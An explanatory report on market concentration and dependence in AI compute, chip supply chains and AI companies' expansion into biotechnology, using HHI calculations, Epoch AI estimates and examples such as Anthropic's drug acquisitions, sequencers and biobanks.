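# Concentrated control of AI, biotechnology and human enhancement infrastructure: power, dependence and governance

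## What is being concentrated, and how is it measured?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and technologies that alter human bodies all rest on infrastructure, meaning resources that many people cannot work without and few can build for themselves. Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of such a resource. The large technology companies own much of the equipment behind AI, and some of these companies and their founders have also invested in drug discovery, brain implants, research on ageing and reproductive technology. Whether the same few actors control all of these fields is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

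A chemist at a small biotechnology firm might use an AI model from a developer such as Anthropic to choose which of ten thousand molecules to synthesise first. The chemist has a contract with one company but depends on a whole chain of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic rents most of the chips its models run on, mainly from Amazon and Google, and its rival OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. These cloud companies get their chips from a few designers, who depend on even fewer suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

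Economists call the supplier in such a relation upstream and the customer downstream. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Rather than a simple chain, they found a network with loops, where one company may sell to another, invest in it and compete with it.

### The layers

According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), a recurring theme of debate is that a few corporations and countries control most of the compute, talent and datasets behind the most advanced AI. Such claims are common and hard to check as stated, since talent has no obvious unit of measurement.

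Compute is the specialised computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects only peak speed, so two clusters with the same count can differ in memory, networking and how many hours a day they are in use.

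Most of this compute is in the data centres of hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres and rent out capacity. The term usually covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Meta, which mostly uses its capacity itself. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to their owner rather than to the company renting them, so a company can use an enormous amount of compute while owning almost none.

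A frontier lab is a developer of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Definitions of the frontier differ. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that some definitions depend on dangerous capabilities, some governments set a threshold of training computation, and some critics regard the term as hype. The commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 define a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so a lab can lose its frontier status if it doesn't keep improving its models.

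Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The chemist could install one on the firm's own machines and keep using it without anyone's permission, but the chips in those machines would come from much the same factories.

The chemist's own field has further layers, and control works differently in each:

- Biological data, such as genome sequences, protein structures and patient records, can serve many users at once, so whoever holds a dataset exercises control by keeping it secret or licensing it.
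- Laboratories are physical and have queues. A firm that has a list of promising molecules and no laboratory to test them in has only a list.
- A patent lets its owner exclude others by law, normally for twenty years from filing, even from something they could easily make.
- An implanted device ties one person to one manufacturer for repairs, software and spare parts.

Ownership in these layers is often indirect. A company may work through an affiliated research institution, meaning a spin-out, foundation, institute or university laboratory tied to the company or its founders by ownership, money, compute or licences. Counting only what the company holds in its own name misses these affiliates, but including every university that receives a cloud discount would overstate the company's control.

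### Where treatment ends

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities or lifespan beyond what treating disease requires. This definition depends on what counts as disease, which people disagree about.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads or stimulates brain activity and connects it to a computer. If a person with paralysis uses an implanted BCI to move a cursor by intending to move a hand, nearly everyone would call this therapy. A software update might then let the same person type faster than any able-bodied typist, with no new surgery or hardware. One familiar view in medical ethics holds that treatment restores the functioning that is normal for the human species, so the update would become an enhancement at around the speed of an ordinary typist. Opponents reply that "normal" is a statistical fact without moral weight, and that better functioning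 is a benefit whether it is above or below normal. Ageing is an awkward case for the normal-function view. Decline at eighty is normal for the species, so a drug that prevented it would be an enhancement, even if it worked by preventing heart disease and dementia.

The dispute also affects measured market share. A company that sells implants only to patients has no share of the enhancement market if one counts present uses, but may have a large share if one counts what the device could do.

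### Three measures

Suppose 25 firms rent out AI compute. The five largest have 20%, 18%, 16%, 14% and 12% of the market, and the other 20 have 1% each.

The simplest measure is the combined share of the top five firms, here 80%, but it does not show how that share is divided among them. A market in which one firm has 60% and four others have 5% each also gives 80%, though few customers would think the two markets alike.

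The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding the shares up, so that large firms weigh more:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the imaginary market, the sum is 400 + 324 + 256 + 196 + 144, plus 20 for the small firms, or 1,340. The lopsided market, with the same twenty small firms, scores 3,720. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to 0. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score. For a score of 1,340, that is about seven and a half firms.

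American merger policy supplies the usual benchmarks. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) puts moderate concentration between 1,000 and 1,800 and high concentration above 1,800. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal in either of two cases, though the companies may rebut the presumption:

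- the merger raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800;
- the merger raises the index by more than 100 points and creates a firm with over 30% of the market.

The 2010 guidelines set these thresholds higher, at 2,500 with a rise of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the 2023 version returned to the 1982 levels. After the change of administration, the FTC under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a lawyers' guide from July, describes them as still in use, though the agencies are free to revise them later.

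So the imaginary market is moderately concentrated. It includes twenty small firms because five firms alone would score at least 2,000 however they divided the market. If the firms with 14% and 12% merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, 336 points, to 1,676, and neither presumption would apply. If the largest firm bought the fifth-largest, the index would reach 1,820 and the new firm would have 32% of the market, so both presumptions would apply.

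The index for compute rental would still be 1,340 if all 25 firms bought their chips from the same maker and could use no other maker's chips. But if that chipmaker's factory burned down, all 25 would stop growing at once, and splitting work between several of them would not protect customers. The chipmaker could also decide which firms survive. If it stopped supplying the twenty small firms, they closed, and their customers moved to the big five in proportion to size, the index would jump to about 2,060. The rental figures would therefore reflect the chipmaker's power only after it had been used.

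The chipmaker here holds a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with few or no substitutes, so whoever controls it can stop everyone downstream. The third measure, which is more qualitative than numerical, is to check for chokepoints by asking at each layer who could carry on if the supplier stopped.

Akimitsu's figures, which are as of July 2026, suggest that the real AI supply chain has roughly this shape.

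| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate about AI monopolies has focused on the least concentrated layer. The figures at the bottom of the table support this better than those at the top. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many models and switch between them, and its customers are presumably those least attached to any one supplier. The cloud figure covers all cloud services, not just AI compute, so it does not show how concentrated AI compute is.

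The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of layer. Measured across the organisations that release frontier models, the index for 2025 was around 490, which is very low. Measured by country, it was far higher. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American ones 68, and the squares of those two national shares alone add up to about 4,040. The lower figure is more useful to a user worried about a single company's prices, and the higher one to a government worried about export bans.

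Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI for AI hardware from documented relationships between companies rather than from sales, so it can't be compared directly with HHIs based on market share. Their figure is 0.054, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale, which would indicate a very competitive market if it were based on sales. They expect that revenue shares would give a higher figure. Their network is better suited to showing which organisations are upstream of others. When they ranked organisations by their position in the flow of goods and services, TSMC was furthest upstream, and American government agencies were among those furthest downstream. They built the network from public documents, starting with 36 model developers, so it is likely to miss private deals and more distant suppliers.

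Even a cheap input can be a dangerous chokepoint. Suppose a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. Doubling the metal's price would raise the chip's cost by only about 0.1%, but the chip can't be made without it. Gallium is close to this case. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, put it under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu therefore locates the threat in the loss of supply rather than in higher prices, which seems right for minerals. For rented compute, price is also a threat because compute is a large part of any AI developer's costs.

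### Concentration, dependence and power

A high share does not by itself give its holder power over anyone. If a company owns the only patent on a drug that no patient wants, the index is 10,000, but the patent gives the company no power over patients. A firm may also have won its share by being better or cheaper than its rivals, and may lose it as soon as it no longer is.

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offered a way to keep these things apart. Dependence means needing something from another party that is hard to get elsewhere. Emerson's principle is that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, or in symbols:

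P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, accounting for switching costs. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects, leaving their exact form to be determined case by case. Power in this sense is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries, so a supplier's good behaviour so far is weak evidence that it lacks power. Emerson also calls power "a property of the social relation", so describing a company as powerful means little without saying whom it has power over.

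Dependence can be severe even where concentration is low. If twelve companies of equal size sold brain implants, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 833, below the range for moderate concentration. Patients could choose among all twelve before surgery, but switching afterwards would require another operation. A laboratory that has built its data, procedures and staff training around one AI model faces a similar but milder dependence.

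If power comes from dependence, the weaker party can reduce the stronger party's power by changing how much each depends on the other. Emerson derived four ways an unequal relation can move back towards balance. The weaker party can place less value on what the stronger one supplies, or find other sources. The stronger party can come to need something from the weaker one, or lose its own alternatives, as when customers band together and leave a supplier nobody else to sell to.

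An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. This makes it less dependent on each supplier but does much less to reduce its dependence on TSMC, because several suppliers can rely on TSMC to package their chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that users face the same problem, since the models available to them may all depend on one cloud provider or chip supplier. Marciniak also argues that market power can turn into private governance, in which a company makes rules through its contracts, access decisions and technical design.

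The companies that rent infrastructure to Anthropic also depend on it. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers, so a provider that cut it off would damage its own investment. In Emerson's terms, each side still has strong power over the other, but one side's advantage over the other has shrunk. This mutual dependence does not protect the chemist, who needs both Anthropic and its provider but whose business neither would miss.

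## Who owns AI's computing power, and who uses it?

The companies that rent chips to Anthropic are also among the largest owners of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, whereas the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

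These figures stop at the end of 2025 because the next quarter's numbers were not yet final. It is unclear how the hyperscalers' share has changed since then. Nvidia told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU compute in one quarter. Some of those chips may now belong to Anthropic, which Epoch AI says planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

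### How the estimates work

No hyperscaler publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company says only that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, without breaking the figure down. The researchers therefore use estimates from outside analysts, such as Bloomberg's, who put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3%. They then compare the results with each company's capital spending. They raised Meta's share of data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13% because keeping it at 11% would have meant that a shrinking part of Meta's budget went to Nvidia in 2025, when Meta was spending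 heavily on AI. They also allow for the 5–10% discount that hyperscalers get on servers. Finally, they run the model many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and report the median.

The weakest point is probably that most of the analysts' figures describe 2024. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so the shares for more than half of the stock are extrapolations. There is only one outside estimate of Oracle's chip purchases. About a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to other owners, mostly smaller cloud companies, and there is no full breakdown of this group. Chips also enter the count when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

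Another Epoch AI summary, from when the dataset was new, put the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The two summaries' latest figures differ by about four percentage points, half the rise reported in the newer one. Both show a rise, so the direction looks more reliable than the exact share.

The Chinese share is probably too low, since it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls. Including them would raise the Chinese share of the world total, about 20 million, to between 6.5% and 13%. Bogaart and colleagues, who count compute by location rather than owner, put about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States.

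H100-equivalents can also understate the share of useful capacity held by a company with a newer fleet. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for inference (running trained models) by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated compute grew only 2.6-fold.

### An index for compute ownership

The published shares are enough to bound the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage shares. Google's 25% contributes 625 points, and Meta's roughly 10% adds about 100. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold 36%.

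- The index is lowest if those three are equal, with 12% each. They then add 432 points, for a total of 1,157.
- It is highest if one of them matches Google at 25%, another has 11% and the third has nothing. They then add 746 points, for a total of 1,471.

Oracle's share is clearly above zero, since it bought an estimated 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, so the true value is probably nearer the lower bound. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud, has about 4% of the world total, and Elon Musk's xAI has about 3%. Together with all Chinese owners, counted as one company, they would add only about 50 points. Compute ownership is therefore moderately concentrated by the standards of American merger policy.

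Customers can rent only some of the AI computing power that large technology companies own. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for itself.

More importantly, the index doesn't measure concentration among chipmakers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65% of the roughly 20 million sold by all makers. Squaring that share alone gives about 4,200, far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

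Google's TPUs reduce its dependence on Nvidia, but TSMC manufactures both companies' chips and depends on ASML's lithography machines. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and memory chips, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The five hyperscalers were in effect competing for the same limited supply. China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

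Nvidia's power also varies by customer. Nvidia depends on five buyers for about half of its data-centre revenue, and at least two of them, Google and Amazon, make their own chips in large numbers. Small cloud companies have no comparable bargaining power. The higher prices they pay may reflect this, although ordinary bulk discounts would also explain the difference.

### The users

It is also hard to tell from ownership figures who trains and runs the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total compute five frontier labs were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

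| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of these estimates depends on what each company has disclosed. OpenAI published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts that capacity into an estimated number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

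The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It comes mainly from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025, however, was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or a mistake in the memo could explain the difference.

For DeepMind the difficulty is in dividing up Google. The model starts with about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and the researchers guess that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

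3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

The interval is wide mainly because of the two guesses. Google owns by far the most compute, yet its lab may well have had less of it to use than OpenAI, which owns almost none.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The labs' share would be about 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Slower installation would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, however, which would lower the second figure. The conclusion that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's compute therefore seems sound, though the margin is not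 huge.

Much of the remaining computing power runs products that few people think of as frontier AI. Meta and Google use large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems make enough money that the teams running them can compete with the companies' own AI labs for chips. Some of what is left goes to smaller developers, image and video generation, robotics and biology.

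### Landlord, investor and rival

OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips because they could not have paid for so many up front. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, less than its cloud bill of $6.8 billion. The hyperscalers could pay for data centres with profits from older businesses, and building them now takes up most of their operating profits. The labs' bills have kept growing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

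Renting still leaves the labs with some of the risks of ownership. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it would have to keep paying even if demand for its models fell. Both labs are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute.

Anthropic already used Amazon and Google as computing providers, and in 2026 it added SpaceX and CoreWeave, which also supplies OpenAI. A developer that wants to avoid the large providers can try a smaller cloud provider or, in some countries, a public computing facility.

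Several of the companies that rent out computing power have other interests in the AI developers that use it. Google rents chips to Anthropic and is also an investor in the company. It sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud, while DeepMind's Gemini competes with Claude for customers. Competition authorities have investigated partnerships of this kind, but the money involved helps explain why they persist.

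According to Epoch AI, when Anthropic sells through a cloud company, it counts the whole price as its own revenue, pays for the compute, and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the gross margin. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Google's cloud and the compute costs $40. Google receives the $40 plus half of the remaining $60, for a total of $70, even though the customer chose a rival's model. With gross margins between 40% and 80%, the cloud company would receive $60–80.

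This gives Google a good reason to want Anthropic to succeed. But DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, and in a shortage Google decides which of the two gets them. Shortages do happen, as in the first months of 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. DeepMind probably also pays less than half as much for its compute as a lab that rents Nvidia chips, because TPUs are cheaper to run and DeepMind doesn't have to cover a cloud provider's profit.

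The terms can also change. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue it made from selling access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Since the companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received none of that revenue, though it may have gained something else in exchange.

Epoch AI reports that SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about half as much computing power as SpaceX's own lab was using at the end of 2025. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, also rents capacity from SpaceX, a much smaller competitor. Apparently, even a lab's direct rivals will supply it with compute if the rent is high enough. That makes a cut-off less likely while demand is strong, but gives the lab little protection if the owner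 later wants the chips back.

### Could two labs end up using most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if a 20% share kept growing as fast as OpenAI's compute has, quadrupling every year, while the world total tripled. Each year the share would be multiplied by 4/3, so that after *t* years

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

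The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. It can't keep growing at this rate, because it would pass 100% in the sixth year.

The outcome is very sensitive to the two growth rates, as the same formula shows with other values.

| Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Share doubles in | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 84% |
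| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years | reaches 100% after 3.4 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years | 50% |
| 3× | 3× | never | 20% |

Newer data suggest the assumption about world growth is slightly high. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Josh You also finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because chips keep getting cheaper for a given speed, the labs' computing capacity should be growing faster than their spending.

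Physical and financial limits would probably slow the two labs before their share got close to 100%. Once they had taken up most of the spare compute, they could expand only as fast as the industry made new chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. To quadruple compute every year, that spending would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the labs will have to slow down, though by then they may dominate the use of compute.

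The use of computing power can become more concentrated without any change in ownership. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used 42% of the world's compute, a concentration index based on use would exceed 3,500. The index based on ownership could still be around 1,200, with the same five major owners.

### Does compute buy capability?

If capability depended only on compute, developers with little compute would have models far behind the frontier. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have relatively little compute, so comparing these models with the frontier partly tests this.

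In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on a benchmark index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

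The gap has no obvious trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. These lags are measured at release, so they slightly understate the usual gap, which grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model in that field was another Chinese one, GLM-5.3. All of these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind what the labs have internally.

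Still, a lag of three to seven months is short considering how unevenly compute is distributed. Perhaps more telling, Amazon is one of the world's four largest owners of compute, but its open model, Ergo, trails one from a company with far less. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models in Raschka's comparison, and it came from a lab that had probably ranked third in compute a year earlier.

One likely reason is that frontier labs use much of their research compute for experiments rather than for final training runs. A follower that can see which approaches worked doesn't have to pay for the failed ones. If so, a large stock of compute mainly gives a lab a lead of some months, which it has to keep spending to maintain. The value of that lead depends on the field, since six months may matter little for drafting emails but a great deal for finding security flaws before anyone else can.

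Compute matters more directly once people want to use a model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company planned to release the weights within days so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines. For those without enough machines, the obvious alternative is the cloud, where hyperscalers already offer open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

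## How much of biotechnology do the AI companies control?

A small biotechnology firm that can rent all the compute it wants still faces a long and expensive process to bring a medicine to market. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from finding a biological target to American approval. Deloitte's study of twenty large drugmakers found that bringing one drug to market cost an average of $2.67 billion in 2025, according to 刘 (2026) in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Each stage of development depends on its own scarce resource.

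| Stage | Scarce resource | Main holders | Position of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological data | Genomes, patient records, unpublished experiments | Drugmakers, hospitals, biobanks | License data and host some of it |
| Predictive models | Training data, skilled staff, compute | AI companies, biotechs, universities | Strong, but with open competitors |
| Laboratory tests | Equipment, staff, time | Drugmakers, contract laboratories | A few laboratories of their own |
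| Clinical trials | Patients, hospital sites, money | Drugmakers, supervised by regulators | Planning software; Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs have no drug in trials yet |
| Manufacture | Approved factories | Drugmakers, contract manufacturers | Software for checking documents |

### From selling tools to owning drugs

Anthropic started by selling software. In its October 2025 launch statement, *Claude for Life Sciences*, the company said it aimed to support the whole process from early discovery to commercialisation. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup that had been working in secret, for a reported $400 million in stock (Ellis-Taitt, 2026, *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*). It launched Claude Science, a workbench for researchers, in June and announced its own biology laboratory in September.

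Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine in July was stranger, because Mithril had one full-time employee. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate eleven outside laboratories. The company was developing an antibody that attaches to muscle cells with one arm and to the tissue around them with the other, to restore a connection that fails in some rare muscular dystrophies. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the first results in mice. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. If the two groups were similar in size, chance alone would fairly often produce a gap in deaths that large, so the strength result is more encouraging.

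Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes these programmes alongside research partnerships with six organisations, including the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb. Anthropic expects human trials of a Mithril drug in late 2028 at the earliest. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the company is choosing diseases that drugmakers consider unprofitable, and hopes to improve its models through first-hand experience. Choosing these diseases also keeps it from competing with its customers, at least for now.

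OpenAI has stayed closer to software. It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and chemistry, in April 2026 and bought Orchestra Bio in October for an undisclosed sum. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents monitor studies, track timelines and flag likely delays. The purchase doesn't give OpenAI any drugs, but a drugmaker that runs its projects through such a platform may find it harder to replace than a model that only suggests molecules, since the platform would hold the working record of every project.

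Of the AI companies, Google's parent, Alphabet, has moved furthest into biotechnology. It founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs using methods that grew out of DeepMind's work on proteins. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with "continued significant investment from Alphabet". The company's three rounds total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). At Deloitte's average cost per approved drug, that would pay for about three.

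Two days after the round, Isomorphic signed an agreement with Merck, which is known as MSD outside North America. Under the terms described in AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), Isomorphic designs small molecules for one type of cancer, and MSD contributes its own curated data. MSD then develops and sells any resulting drugs, and pays Isomorphic an upfront fee, milestone payments and royalties. So even the best-funded AI drug company has left the later stages of this project to an established drugmaker.

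### How dependent are the drugmakers?

刘 reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers were Anthropic customers at the end of September 2026. The count includes only companies that had paid at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. Large drugmakers spend billions of dollars a year on research, so the figure shows how widely they have tried Claude but is very weak evidence of how much they need it.

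Several drugmakers buy from rival suppliers. Novo Nordisk partners with OpenAI and also uses Claude Science, according to *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026). Bristol Myers Squibb gave more than 30,000 employees access to Claude in May (Quartz, 2026), but it also has its own computing cluster. Nvidia's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry’s Most Advanced AI Factory* says the drugmaker is adding a second. Owning chips makes the company less dependent on hyperscalers, but not on Nvidia.

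Companies could come to depend on AI through routine work. Enveda, one of Anthropic's six partners, tested Claude on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all eleven problems human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and staff time fell from over 25 hours to under three. A company that reorganised its quality department around this saving would struggle to return to its old process, although it could probably switch to another model.

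Anthropic also decides what its customers may do with its models. Safety restrictions on the strongest ones block some biological questions because the answers could help someone make a weapon. 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, describes a verification programme that lets trusted institutions work under looser restrictions. There is a good reason for such a programme, but under it a private company judges which biologists are trustworthy, and a small, unverified laboratory gets a less useful tool than a large, verified drugmaker.

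### Sequencers and biobanks

Biology has its own concentrated layers, and AI companies control few of them. The clearest case is DNA sequencing. Most laboratories read DNA with machines from the American company Illumina. Analysts have usually put its share of the global market between two-thirds and four-fifths in recent years. Squaring a 66% share alone gives an HHI of more than 4,300, which makes sequencing about as concentrated as AI chips. A laboratory that buys an Illumina machine must keep buying Illumina's chemicals to run it, so it depends on the company for the life of the machine. Illumina's position was central to the dispute over its purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company.

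But competition has increased. Ultima Genomics and Element Biosciences sell cheaper alternatives for some uses, while Pacific Biosciences and Oxford Nanopore lead in reading long stretches of DNA. In 2025 China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers, which pushed Chinese laboratories towards the domestic maker MGI. Nvidia supplies chips and software that analyse data from several of these companies' machines, but it doesn't make sequencers.

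Biobanks, which store samples and health data from large numbers of people, are harder to rank. Market shares would mean little, because one person can be in several biobanks and one biobank may hold whole genomes where another has only a few hundred thousand genetic markers per person. Among the largest collections:

- UK Biobank, a charity, has whole genomes and long-term health records for about 500,000 volunteers. Academic and company researchers can apply to use them.
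- All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, had released more than 400,000 genomes by 2025.
- Regeneron, a drugmaker, has sequenced the protein-coding DNA of nearly three million people through partnerships with health systems, and it controls access to much of the result.
- 23andMe had about 15 million customers when it went bankrupt in 2025. A non-profit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki outbid Regeneron, paying $305 million.

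Funders can buy early access to data, even from a biobank created to serve the public. Four drugmakers, none of them an AI company, helped pay for UK Biobank's genome sequencing and got nine months of exclusive access in return.

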